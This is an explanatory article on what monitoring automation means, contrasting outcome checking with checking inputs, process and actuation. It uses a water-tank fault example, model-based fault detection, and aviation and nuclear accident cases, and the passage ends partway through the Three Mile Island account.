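# What it means to monitor automation: checking outcomes, or checking inputs, process and actuation

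## What is a supervisor asked to do when told to monitor automation?

Automation is machinery or software that takes over work a person would otherwise do, including some of the watching and deciding. Someone is almost always still in charge of it. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise refineries, and drivers supervise cruise control. They are all given much the same instruction, which is to monitor the automation. This can mean checking its outcomes, or it can mean checking its inputs, process and actuation. A household heating system illustrates both jobs.

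Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, goes out, and comes back to a room at 20 degrees. Saying the heating works can mean only that the room is warm, or it can also mean that every step behind the warmth is right: the sensor reads the true temperature, the thermostat is running the winter programme, it signals for heat when the reading falls, and the boiler lights when it receives the signal. On a sunny afternoon the room can stay at 20 degrees even if the boiler is broken, so a person who checks only the room won't discover the fault until the room cools after dark.

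### Supervisory control

Engineers call the person's side of this arrangement supervisory control. The person sets goals for the automation, watches it and steps in when necessary, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan came to the idea through space flight, where a signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant craft, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. He proposed dividing control, with some of the intelligence on the ground and some on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, traces this history. Air defence crews had gone from aiming guns to overseeing computers that pick targets and launch missiles.

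In Sheridan's layout, two computers sit between the person and the equipment. The first takes the operator's instructions, returns advice, and sends commands to the second, which runs the process. The operator normally has no direct contact with the second computer. A manual operator moves the controls and sees the results directly or on an instrument, while a supervisor sees what the computers pass along. Much of what the supervisor knows about the automation therefore comes through the automation itself, which is why an independent source (evidence that does not pass through the sensor, data or software in question) is so useful to anyone checking it.

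Sheridan lists five functions that stay with people across many kinds of system:

- **Plan:** choose the goals and a strategy for reaching them.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into instructions for the computer, such as a new mode (a state that determines which rule the automation follows and which targets it pursues) or a new setpoint (the value it has to hold).
- **Monitor:** divide attention among the displays to make sure that the system is running well and close to its setpoint.
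- **Intervene:** interrupt with new commands, or take direct control, when something abnormal happens or the machine drifts.
- **Learn:** use experience to improve one's mental model of the process, meaning one's working idea of how what goes in becomes what comes out.

The functions form three nested loops. Monitoring, the innermost, leads back to itself because an odd reading leads to more looking. Intervening leads back to teaching, since the supervisor usually then has to give the computer a new target. Learning leads back to planning the next job. Both wider loops depend on monitoring, because supervisors intervene in response to what they find and learn from it. Someone who has watched only results for a year will know what results to expect but may have little idea how the machine produces them.

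### In, on and out of the loop

*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives a second set of terms, based on how directly a person controls the machine. A person *in* the loop has direct control, like a driver with a manual gearbox in rush-hour traffic. A person *out* of the loop has no control, or has no feedback on how the automated controller is managing the machine. A person *on* the loop is a supervisor, whose only job is to make sure that the automation does what its designers built it to do, but who must be able to intervene if it fails.

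Barshi, who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, uses a coffee maker to explain the difference between being out of the loop and supervising a machine. The owner fills the reservoir, checks the beans, puts a cup under the brewing head, sets the timer and goes to bed. The owner is then out of the loop, and the only feedback is the smell of coffee in the morning. To supervise the machine through the night, the owner would need some indication of its current state. The owner would also have to know the exact sequence of states in making a cup of coffee, to predict when the next change is due and what might prevent it. An alarm clock could ring just before each change so that the owner could get up and confirm that it went right. This would leave little time for sleep, and people find sustained watching hard even during the day.

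Airliners have something close to that imaginary coffee maker. Designers of flight management systems, the computers that guide an aircraft along its route, gave pilots a flight mode annunciator, which shows the automation's current state. It sometimes also shows a transition, such as the "altitude capture" between a climb and level flight.

A person on the loop may be doing either of the two monitoring jobs. A coffee drinker who sleeps until six and then looks into the cup has checked only the result, but is still in charge of the machine and still has time to brew another. The second half of Barshi's description of being out of the loop concerns missing feedback, and by that measure this supervisor is already partly out of it. He places airline dispatchers there too when they rely on neural networks that work out flight plans from winds, aircraft weight, traffic and many other variables.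 The dispatchers can read the finished plan, but how the program reached it is mostly opaque.

### From the goal to the outcome

Both jobs are easier to define with automation laid out as a chain of steps. The *inputs* are sensor data, stored data and the goals people have entered. The *process* is what the automation does with those inputs, including the mode it is in and the rule or reasoning it applies. A *command* is the instruction it sends to equipment or another system. *Actuation* is what the equipment does in response, which may differ from the command. The *outcome* is the result in the world.

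| Link | Home heating | Airliner climbing on autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including the goal | Setpoint of 20 degrees, sensor reading, time of day | Altitude that the crew selected, measured altitude and speed |
| Process | Winter programme, with its rule for when to call for heat | Climb mode, then altitude capture |
| Command | Signal to the boiler | Demands for pitch and thrust |
| Actuation | Boiler lights, pump runs | Control surfaces move, engine thrust changes |
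| Outcome | Room temperature | Aircraft level at the altitude that air traffic control assigned |

**Outcome checking** means judging automation by whether its interim or final results stay within acceptable limits. **Parallel checking** means following the automation as it works and checking its inputs, process, commands and actuation against the supervisor's own expectations.

Outcome checking and parallel checking differ in what the supervisor has to know beforehand, not in how often they check. Someone who reads the room thermometer every minute is still checking outcomes. For that, they need only an acceptable range, such as 18 to 22 degrees. Parallel checking requires an expectation for each link, such as what the sensor should read, which programme should be running at this hour, and whether the boiler should be lit.

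Where the chain ends depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An order from the first of Sheridan's two computers is a command when viewed from the operator's side and a goal when viewed from the equipment's side. Similarly, a lit burner is the outcome for a heating engineer responsible only for the boiler, but a step towards a warm room for the householder. The labels therefore depend on the job, so anyone writing down a duty to monitor has to define the boundary first.

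Most real jobs mix the two kinds of checking. A pilot monitors the altitude, which is an outcome, and also the mode that is producing it. A supervisor may verify every link during a delicate phase and then check results only loosely for an hour. Parallel checking is also incomplete if it stops at the commands, because what matters in the end is what the aircraft does. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) observes that many pilots equate managing the flight path with controlling it, by hand or by setting the automation. It argues that this leaves the task cycle unfinished, because nothing in it confirms that the inputs were correct or that the aircraft is following the path.

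Timing also limits what a supervisor can check. Hawley and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's scale of ten levels of automation, whose upper levels differ in when the operator finds out about an action. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto it. At both levels the operator can examine a command before any equipment responds. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It informs the operator afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator altogether. A supervisor at level 8 who never requests information can check only outcomes, even if the job description calls for more.

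### How the definitions in use divide the work

In Sheridan's description of monitoring, as Hawley and colleagues give it, "close to setpoint" is an outcome check, in which the supervisor compares an actual value with a target. "Operating well" is vaguer and could mean anything from an absence of alarms to a sound process at every step. The triggers for intervening differ in the same way, since drift from the setpoint is an outcome, while "abnormal conditions" is as open to interpretation as "operating well". A supervisor could therefore read the whole description in good faith either as requiring only outcome checks or as requiring them to follow the process.

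SKYbrary's *Flight Path Monitoring* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, gives a much longer definition. The pilot observes and interprets flight path data, the aircraft's configuration, the automation modes and the on-board systems. The pilot also makes "a cognitive comparison of real-time data against the expected values, modes and procedures", observes the other pilot, and intervenes in time if something deviates. The pilot must do this whenever the aircraft is moving, including while taxiing, and must monitor its energy state (roughly, whether it has the speed and height it needs) as well as its trajectory.

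Much of this definition describes parallel checking. Modes are part of the process, and configuration, such as flap and landing gear position, shows whether equipment has responded. The definition includes the other pilot because a person enters the goals, and a wrong entry is a wrong input. Elsewhere, SKYbrary describes both pilots watching the flying pilot's selections, the mode activations and the aircraft's responses, which roughly correspond to input, process and actuation. The entry also treats intent as the basis of monitoring: what the system is going to do, where the aircraft is heading and what the other pilot plans. Pilots need an idea of what should happen next so that they can compare the displays with it.

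Driving standards divide the word differently. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the car industry as J3016, is the source of the familiar Levels 0 to 5. It defines monitoring in general as a range of functions in which a person or a machine senses and processes data in real time to operate a vehicle, then recommends four narrower terms wherever the general one is too loose:

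- **Monitoring the user** means assessing whether, and how far, the person is performing the role assigned to them. Cameras that track a driver's eyes do this.
- **Monitoring the driving environment** means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events on the road and preparing a response.
- **Monitoring vehicle performance** means evaluating the vehicle itself. In one example a faulty brake caliper pulls the car to the left and the driver notices it leaving its lane.
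- **Monitoring driving automation system performance** means evaluating whether the automation is doing its part of the driving appropriately. The example is a driver who verifies that adaptive cruise control keeps a proper gap to the car ahead through a curve.

The examples of the last term cover only behaviour that anyone can see from the driver's seat, although the term itself suggests parallel checking. The driver judges the gap, and need not know which vehicle the radar is tracking or what speed the controller has just requested. The driver also watches the road independently of the car's sensors, and so sees the pedestrian and expects the car to slow. The driver therefore checks the situation the sensors should be detecting and how the vehicle responds, but very little in between.

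J3016 also distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. A person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it, and SAE International calls that condition receptivity. Under the 2021 wording, an operator who only waits for a console to beep is receptive but is not monitoring. At Level 3, where the system drives under defined conditions, the user must be receptive to a request to take over, and the system monitors its own performance. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver must supervise, which includes both monitoring the feature and responding to its mistakes. The successor edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), calls for "continual driver supervision" in its short descriptions of Levels 1 and 2, with intervention when needed.

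The definitions also differ in their standard of comparison. Sheridan's supervisor compares the system with a setpoint, and SAE's driver compares it with appropriate driving. SKYbrary's pilot compares it with expected values, modes and procedures, and Barshi's supervisor on the loop compares it with its design. A supervisor could judge the same event differently depending on the standard. For example, automation that accurately pursues a mistaken goal is doing what its designers intended and is close to its setpoint, but the result may still be unacceptable.

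### One instruction, two jobs

Two first officers told to monitor the autopilot during the same climb might do it differently. One watches altitude and speed, sees both stay within limits, and sees the aircraft level off at the altitude in the selector window. The other checks the selected altitude against the air traffic control clearance, looks for the change from climb to altitude capture, checks that pitch and thrust change accordingly, and compares the two altimeters. Both could truthfully say that they had monitored the climb. But if the captain had selected 11,000 feet when the clearance was to 10,000, the officer who compared the altimeter only with the selector would have seen nothing wrong.

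The two officers also have different practical needs. The one who watches the altitude could do the job with one good instrument and a short briefing, while the one who follows the modes needs to understand the autopilot's logic and have time to look. A manager who schedules, trains and equips people only to watch the altitude, but assumes they are following the modes, may not discover the mismatch for years, because on most flights both officers report the same thing.

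Aviation has had a similar problem. The Flight Safety Foundation group noted that people in the industry use "monitoring" quite liberally, and defined it in plain language as "adequately watching, observing, keeping track of, or cross-checking". The only standard in that definition is "adequately", and the group called the definition very broad. It then distinguished how a person monitors from what they monitor. A person monitors by directing attention, checking deliberately and long enough to take something in, and comparing independent sources. They may be monitoring the flight path and the automation that directly affects it, other aircraft systems, operational factors such as weather and loading, or the crew.

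After the US Federal Aviation Administration issued guidance on monitoring procedures in 2003, many airlines renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and revised their manuals to spell out at least some of the duties. The Foundation's group judged from later data that such changes had not been enough. One case it cites is Colgan Air, a US regional carrier that lost an aircraft and everyone aboard in February 2009. The National Transportation Safety Board found that some of the company's guidance referred to the importance of monitoring, and that its simulator training included discussion and evaluation of monitoring. But Colgan gave its pilots no specific training that emphasised the task, and its teamwork course did not teach techniques for it. The finding shows how an airline can require monitoring, and even assess it, while leaving pilots to work out for themselves what it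 involves, though it does not prove that a clearer duty would have saved the flight.

Monitoring is also loosely defined in the accident figures. In a review covering 12 years, the Safety Board found that inadequate "monitoring/challenging" played a role in 84 percent of the major US airline accidents attributed to crew error. The Foundation's own figure for inadequate monitoring and cross-checking in approach and landing accidents is 63 percent. These figures are good evidence that some part of monitoring often fails, but much weaker evidence about which part, since the first combines not noticing a problem with not speaking up, and neither separates checking results from checking modes. A crew that never looked at the airspeed would count the same as a crew that watched it carefully while the automation was in the wrong mode.

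## Which faults can be seen in the outcome, and which only in the inputs or commands?

The choice between the two kinds of monitoring matters only for some faults. If a water main bursts and the tank it feeds runs dry, anyone who looks at the tank will know something is wrong. Other faults leave the outcome looking normal for months, often because the automation is still controlling it well. A single water tank can illustrate both kinds of fault.

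The tank has vertical sides and a base of 2 m². A controller holds the water at 5.0 m by opening and closing an inlet valve, which passes 10 litres a second (L/s) when fully open. A pump draws off 6 L/s whatever the level, so the valve is normally 60% open. One sensor sends its level reading to the controller, the operator's display and an alarm, which sounds below 4.7 m and above 5.3 m. Each 1 L/s difference between inflow and outflow changes the level by 3 cm a minute.

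### How a controller hides a failing valve

Suppose that scale builds up in the valve until it passes only 75% of its normal flow. At 60% open it would deliver 4.5 L/s, and the level would start to fall. When the sensor reading drops below the setpoint, the controller opens the valve further. Most industrial controllers have integral action, which means that they keep changing the command until the reading matches the setpoint, so the level returns to 5.0 m. The command is then 80%, which would normally deliver 8 L/s but now delivers the 6 L/s that the pump removes. If the scale builds up slowly, the level hardly moves at any point, and an operator who monitors only the level will not notice the fault, even with a reading every minute for a year.

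The evidence of the fault is now in the command. Chen (2000), in *Control System Based Loop and Process Monitoring*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, works out where the evidence goes for any loop whose controller removes the whole gap. With slightly simplified symbols, once everything has settled:

change in the true outcome = Δs − b

change in the command = (Δs − b − D) / (Kp × Kv) − v / Kv

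Here Δs is a change of setpoint, and b is the sensor's bias, or how far it reads above the true value. D is how far an outside disturbance would have moved the outcome without correction, and v is an error in the valve's opening. Kv is how far the valve moves per unit of command, and Kp is how far the outcome moves per unit of valve opening.

The valve error and the disturbance do not appear in the first equation because the controller compensates for them completely, so they show up only in the command. Sensor bias and setpoint changes appear in the first equation at full size because the controller cannot correct them. Good feedback control therefore protects the outcome against equipment faults but passes on any error in its own inputs.

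Control engineers have long known about this masking. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) gives the general rule that feedback weakens a fault's effect and so makes it harder to detect. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on process control, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes the failure causes, so that no trend is visible until the process is beyond control.

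The tank gets there when the controller has no correction left to make:

| Flow the valve still passes | Command | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal | 60% | Steady at 5.0 m |
| 90% | 67% | Steady at 5.0 m |
| 75% | 80% | Steady at 5.0 m |
| 60% | 100% | Steady at 5.0 m |
| 50% | 100% | Falls 3 cm a minute |

At half capacity the valve is fully open and passes 5 L/s, so the tank loses 1 L/s. The level takes ten minutes to fall the 30 cm to the alarm. If the valve had been losing one percentage point of its capacity a month, the command would have been climbing for more than three years before the level moved. The time margin, the time between the first visible sign of a fault and the last moment at which stepping in prevents harm, is therefore far longer for someone watching the command than for someone watching the level. The first could have booked a valve replacement, while the second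 finds out when the controller can correct no further. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes an autopilot that offset a slow loss of engine power in the same way until it reached its limit and the aircraft rolled into a dive.

### Limit checks and residuals

The tank's alarm uses limit checking, which tests whether a value lies within a permitted range. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004), a control engineering survey, uses "monitoring" to mean exactly this kind of check, in which a machine compares measurable variables with tolerances and generates alarms for the operator. In what Isermann calls automatic protection, the same check also triggers a countermeasure, such as shutting off the pump when the tank runs low.

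Isermann considers simplicity and reliability the big advantages of limit checks. A limit check needs one reading and one or two thresholds, but no assumptions about how a tank works. It can detect faults whose causes nobody has thought of, provided that they move the reading. But it reacts only after a fairly large change, whether from a large, sudden fault or a small one that grows slowly, and it usually gives little help in finding the cause. A limit check on the tank's level doesn't detect the valve's loss of capacity until that loss exceeds 40%.

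A limit check can also be put on the command. The tank's owner could set an alarm at 75%, which would sound when the valve had lost 20% of its capacity. But on a day when the pump draws 8 L/s instead of 6, the command to a good valve is 80%, and the same alarm sounds. The owner can tolerate the false alarms or raise the limit until it misses most real faults. A better check would need an estimate of what the command should be achieving at the moment.

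Model-based fault detection supplies that idea in the form of a mathematical model that receives the same commands as the real equipment. The residual is the difference between what happened and what the model predicts:

r = y − ŷ(u)

where y is the observed output and ŷ(u) is the output predicted from the command u. For the tank, the model needs only the valve's normal capacity, the base area and a meter on the pump. When the worn valve stands at 80%, the model predicts an inflow of 8 L/s, a surplus of 2 L/s and a level that rises 6 cm a minute. After ten minutes it predicts 5.6 m. The sensor still reads 5.0 m, so the residual is −0.6 m. The steady level, which passed the limit check, is now evidence of a fault, since the water should not be holding still with the valve that far open. On the busy day, when the pump really does draw 8 L/s, the model predicts a steady level and the residual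 stays at zero.

Isermann describes the model as running parallel to the process. A supervisor who thinks "at 80% this tank ought to be filling" is also checking in parallel, doing roughly the same calculation with a much rougher model.

In practice the residual is never exactly zero, because no model is perfect. If the pump's meter is wrong by 1%, the predicted level drifts by about 2.6 m a day, so the model can't run uncorrected for long. Engineers therefore correct it repeatedly from the measurements, or compare prediction and observation over short periods. Over ten minutes the same meter error adds less than 2 cm, so it would not exceed a threshold of 5 cm, which would still catch a valve that had lost only about 3% of its capacity. Someone must also build the model, keep it up to date when the plant changes, and choose the threshold. According to Chen's thesis, the process industries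 had rarely used model-based methods, despite academic interest in them, because many plants are hard to model and each model is a separate piece of skilled work.

Chen proposes a less demanding method, in which each controller reports only whether its command has settled higher or lower than usual. A computer then combines these directions across the plant and looks for a fault that would explain them all. This requires very little knowledge of the plant, and Chen tried it on a simulated chemical reactor and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem for plant control. However, the method has to wait for the plant to settle. Chen also acknowledges that one shift too small to detect could produce a wrong explanation in the version that matches all the deviations at once against a prepared list.

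### Telling one hidden fault from another

An operator can tell from an unusual command that something has changed, but often not what. The valve on the tank would stand at 80% if scale had reduced the valve's capacity by a quarter, if the tank had sprung a leak of 2 L/s, or if the pump were drawing 8 L/s. Chen's second equation combines the valve error and the disturbance into a single number.

More measurements distinguish these causes. If a meter on the inlet reads 6 L/s while the command is at 80%, the valve is at fault. If the inlet meter reads 8 L/s and the pump's meter reads 6, water is escaping somewhere in between. If both read 8, demand has risen and nothing is broken. More generally, Isermann says that a few more measurements between command and output greatly improve the chances of distinguishing faults.

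His survey includes a worked example of the valve that regulates an airliner's cabin pressure by letting air out. An electric motor moves a flap through a 2,500-to-1 gear, and a second motor stands by in case the first fails, so the system has to detect a failure before it can switch. It measures the motor's voltage, current and speed and the positions of the motor shaft and the flap, and calculates four residuals. One compares the voltage with the value implied by the current and speed, and does not use the flap's position. Another compares the flap's position with the shaft's position divided by 2,500, and does not use the voltage. An offset in the flap sensor therefore changes the second of these residuals but not the first, while an offset in the voltage reading does the opposite.

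The engineers tested this with the controller running, so the residuals had to work despite feedback. After they added estimates of the motor's resistance, magnetism and friction, the system could diagnose ten faults, with a calculation that took about 8 milliseconds on a small processor. When the flap sensor failed, the controller could switch to the shaft sensor and keep running. A motor is an easy case because its physics is well known and a few equations describe it. Few supervisors could follow four residuals by eye, but the example shows how much information the links between command and outcome contain.

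Some faults leave even the command and the residual normal. If the tank's valve seizes at exactly 60%, the level stays at 5.0 m, the command stays at 60% and the model's prediction is correct. The fault becomes visible only when the valve has to move. If the pump starts to draw 7 L/s, the command climbs, the valve doesn't move and the level falls 3 cm a minute. To find such a fault earlier, someone has to command the valve to move and check whether it does. Isermann recommends a similar step for equipment that runs at a nearly constant command, where a brief test signal can provide information that passive observation cannot.

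### When the sensor is wrong

Now suppose the valve is sound, but a technician has miscalibrated the level sensor so that it reads 0.5 m low. The controller fills the tank until the sensor reads 5.0 m, when the true level is 5.5 m. This is above the high alarm level, but the alarm uses the same sensor and does not sound. The operator sees a reading equal to the setpoint.

*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) states the same result for an electrolyser, a device that uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It models the measured current as the sum of the true current, a sensor fault and random noise. Unless the controller's design allows for the fault, the measured current settles at the setpoint but the true current does not.

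The command doesn't reveal the sensor bias in the tank either. The pump removes 6 L/s at 5.5 m just as it does at 5.0 m, so the valve returns to 60%. Chen's thesis treats tanks like this separately, because any lasting imbalance keeps moving the level and Kp is effectively infinite. In the second equation, dividing by an infinite Kp removes the sensor bias from the command. If the water instead drained by gravity through a hole in the bottom, a deeper tank would drain faster. The outflow at 5.5 m would be about 6.3 L/s, and the valve would settle near 63%. An attentive operator might notice the increase of three percentage points, or might attribute it to something other than the sensor.

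A residual can catch this fault if it happens suddenly. When the sensor slips by 0.5 m, the reading drops at once from 5.0 m to 4.5 m, and no command explains the drop. As the controller refills the tank, the model's prediction climbs to 5.5 m while the reading climbs back to 5.0 m, so the residual stays at −0.5 m. This works only if the model started from the true level and nobody has since corrected it with the faulty reading. If the sensor was already wrong when the plant started up, the model started with the same error and the residual is zero. Slow drift is nearly as hard to catch. Raising the true level by half a metre takes 1,000 litres, and spread over a month that is less than a thousandth of a litre a second, far below what the meters could detect.

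The operator's remaining option is to check an independent source, such as a sight glass on the side of the tank, a dipstick or a second sensor of a different type. The value of this check depends on how independent the source is. If the technician calibrated both sensors against the same faulty reference, they will agree and both be wrong. If two sensors disagree, the operator knows that at least one has failed but needs a third piece of evidence to decide which.

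Some sensors also check themselves. Chen describes a design from Oxford University that reports each reading with an estimate of its uncertainty and a status. "Clear" means the reading is normal, and "blurred" means the sensor has found a fault and partly corrected for it. "Blind" means the sensor has stopped using live data and is projecting the value from its history, so no controller should use it for feedback. These reports give a supervisor a way to check an input that an ordinary display doesn't offer. However, they only cover faults that the sensor's own diagnosis can recognise, and a "clear" status still comes from the device that may be faulty.

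### When the goal is wrong

In the last fault, no equipment is broken. The day's work order calls for 5.0 m, but the operator types 5.2 m. The sensor is accurate, the valve settles at 60%, and the controller fills the tank to 5.2 m, which matches the entry but not the work order. The model predicts all of this correctly, so the residual is zero. A residual shows only whether the equipment responds to its commands as it should.

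A fixed limit would catch a larger slip, since a setpoint of 5.5 m would take the level past the alarm at 5.3 m. Some alarms, however, sound when the level strays too far from the setpoint, and these would not catch a setpoint of 5.5 m. The reliable check is to compare the entry with the work order, ideally before the controller acts on the entry. The work order is the independent source here, as the sight glass is for the sensor.

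| Fault in the tank | Level on the display | Settled command | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve passes 75% of normal flow | 5.0 m | 80% | Command against what it should achieve (the residual) |
| Valve passes 50% of normal flow | Falls 3 cm a minute | 100% | Command straight away; limit check on the level after ten minutes |
| Tank leaks 2 L/s | 5.0 m | 80% | Residual, then inlet and pump meters to find the cause |
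| Valve has seized at 60% | 5.0 m | 60% | A deliberate test, or the next change in demand |
| Sensor has always read 0.5 m low | 5.0 m, but the true level is 5.5 m | 60% | Independent source for the level |
| Operator entered 5.2 m instead of 5.0 m | 5.2 m | 60% | Entry against the work order |

A limit check on the level would find only one of the faults in the table, and it would find that one late. Faults that move the level quickly, such as a badly tuned controller or a burst pipe, would give different results. The table also doesn't show how often each fault occurs. A plant with clean water, good valves and well-kept sensors might run for decades without most of them.

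### Does it help to show supervisors the command?

Since so many faults appear in the command, an obvious remedy is to show it to the supervisor. The command can also reveal a wrong goal before the automation reaches it. When the operator types 5.2 m, a fast controller opens the valve fully within a second or so, but the level takes about 100 seconds to rise the extra 20 cm. Before the level had visibly changed, anyone watching the valve could ask why the tank was filling.

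People may overlook a command even when it is in plain view. Norman quotes an airline captain's 1987 report of a fuel leak that was making one wing lighter than the other. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the same control wheel that the pilots use, so all three crew members could see the growing correction. None of them noticed it until the flight engineer had found an odd reading on a fuel gauge and the captain began to look around. Norman suggested that an autopilot should alert the crew when it is compensating more than usual. Bainbridge had likewise concluded that the automation should monitor the variables for unusual movement.

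Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tested directly whether a copy of the command helps a supervisor. They started with a simulation of a controller chasing a moving target, using a standard model of how people track targets. The controller's command is proportional to the distance between the target and its own position, after a delay of 0.14 seconds. An observer who sees only the position has to take the position itself as the best guess at the target. An observer who also sees the command can work backwards, dividing the command by the controller's gain and adding the result to the position:

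estimated target = u / Kp + y

In this formula, Kp is the controller's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given distance. The command runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the movement it produces, so the second estimate lags less. The typical (root-mean-square) error fell by about 30%, from 0.6645 to 0.4629, which shows that the command contains useful information about the goal. However, the simulated observer knows the gain exactly and calculates perfectly, which might not be true of a person.

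In the experiment, ten people aged 20 to 26 acted as supervisors. A human operator, standing in for the automation, used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, occasionally switching between them. The supervisor saw the cursor and all three targets and pressed a key to indicate which one the operator was following. Each supervisor did this for 90 seconds under each of three conditions. In one, they had no access to the operator's joystick movements. In another, they could see a second joystick, linked to the operator's by a bar, moving in front of them. In the third, they rested a hand on that joystick and felt it move.

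| | No command | Command seen | Command felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the correct target | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay in identifying a switch | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |
| Operator's own tracking error | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

Supervisors were most accurate when they felt the command and least accurate when they saw it, and only the difference between these two conditions was significant. The experiment therefore did not show that either form is better than giving supervisors no information about the command, and it does not support the idea that showing them the command helps. Several participants said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting because they already had four moving objects to follow on the screen.

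The differences were small, and the overall effect of condition only just reached statistical significance. The operator tracked less accurately whenever the bar linked the joysticks, because of the added weight and the resistance of the supervisor's hand. Since the supervisors' performance depended heavily on how well the operator tracked, both command conditions were harder than the condition without the command, and the study may understate the benefit of feeling the command. The comparison between seeing and feeling was also unequal, because the supervisors had practised with a hand on the joystick but not with it merely in view, and the operator's error was slightly larger when the supervisors watched the joystick.

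Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace the human operator with a motor, which would remove much of this variation. Their task also required people to recognise a goal within about half a second while their eyes were busy. An operator looking for a valve that has crept from 60% to 80% has months to notice and could use a simple chart, so neither the benefit of touch nor the distraction of sight applies directly to the tank.

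## Where did the first warning appear in real accidents?

The water tank had one fault at a time, and its operator had nothing else to do. In real accidents, supervisors have other work, instruments give conflicting readings, and a fault may pass through several links of the chain before anyone notices it. Official investigators have reconstructed the five accidents below in enough detail to compare the first sign, when evidence of the fault was present somewhere the supervisors could have looked, with the visible outcome, when the result itself had gone wrong.

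### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The first officer was flying the plane, and the captain was also his instructor. It was the seventeenth flight of the first officer's training on passenger services. A third pilot, the safety pilot, sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

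The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one began giving wrong readings soon after take-off and read −8 feet during the approach. It did not flag the reading as faulty, so the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, kept using it. The captain's display also showed −8 feet, while the first officer's showed the correct height from the right altimeter.

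Air traffic control had directed the aircraft to join the approach close to the airport. It lined up with the runway at 2,000 feet, only 5.5 nautical miles out and about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping line it should follow down. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time, so they selected a mode that holds a fixed rate of descent. The autothrottle should then have held the selected speed, but it switched to "retard flare", the mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown, because the false height was below 27 feet, the flaps were out and the aircraft was no longer holding an altitude. The word RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

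From there on, the equipment carried out its commands. The engines produced the idle thrust that the autothrottle commanded. The autopilot, which used the correct altimeter, kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose as the speed fell. About 100 seconds after the descent began, the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control columns to warn that the wings were close to stalling, or losing their lift.

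| Seconds before the stall warning | What the pilots could have seen | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| About 98 | RETARD appears where the display should show the speed-holding mode | Process |
| About 40 | Thrust levers stay at idle after the last flap setting, when thrust should normally rise | Command and actuation |
| 24 | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots, at 750 feet | Outcome |
| About 15 | Nose rises past 5 degrees, on its way to 10 | Outcome |
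| 9 | Box around the speed reading turns amber and flashes | Alarm on the outcome |

The stall warning came at about 460 feet. In simulator tests, pilots could still save the aircraft with the normal technique up to about five seconds later. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward at once, but he probably let go when the captain took control, and the autothrottle moved them back to idle. The crew did not select full thrust until nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. Someone who understood the mode display therefore had a margin of about 105 seconds, while someone who watched only the speed had about 30 seconds.

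For the first 75 seconds of the descent, the crew wanted idle thrust and a falling speed. They were then busy with the landing checklist, which was late, perhaps because reaching the glide path from above had taken extra work. They spent nine seconds of the checklist repeatedly trying to arm the speed brakes. Partway through it, the captain called out "500 feet", which he could have read on the right-hand side of his display. On the left-hand side, at the same eye level, the speed was about 125 knots, 19 knots too low. The safety pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew.

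An earlier sign came almost 11 minutes before the stall warning, when a horn warned that the landing gear was not down, although the aircraft was above 8,000 feet and nobody was trying to land. The captain remarked "radio altimeter". About 70 seconds before the stall warning, the safety pilot said they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain confirmed it.

The crew had found the faulty input, but they did not know what depended on it. Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch investigators, explains that the autothrottle on this aircraft always took its height from the left altimeter, even with the right-hand autopilot flying, and that Boeing's manuals and training material for pilots did not mention this. A crew using the right-hand autopilot therefore had good reason to believe that they had isolated the fault.

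### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, involved a failure between command and actuation. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. About ten seconds later, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close. The control system sent the signal to close it and a light on the control panel went out, but the valve stayed open.

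The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. No instrument showed the valve's position. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was closed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that cooling water drained through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The operators were also watching an outcome, the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and it misled them about how much water the reactor held. As pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water into the tank, so the tank's level rose while the reactor was losing water. Fearing that the system would overfill, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water within the first few minutes. About two hours into the accident, the top of the core was no longer under water, and much of the fuel later melted.

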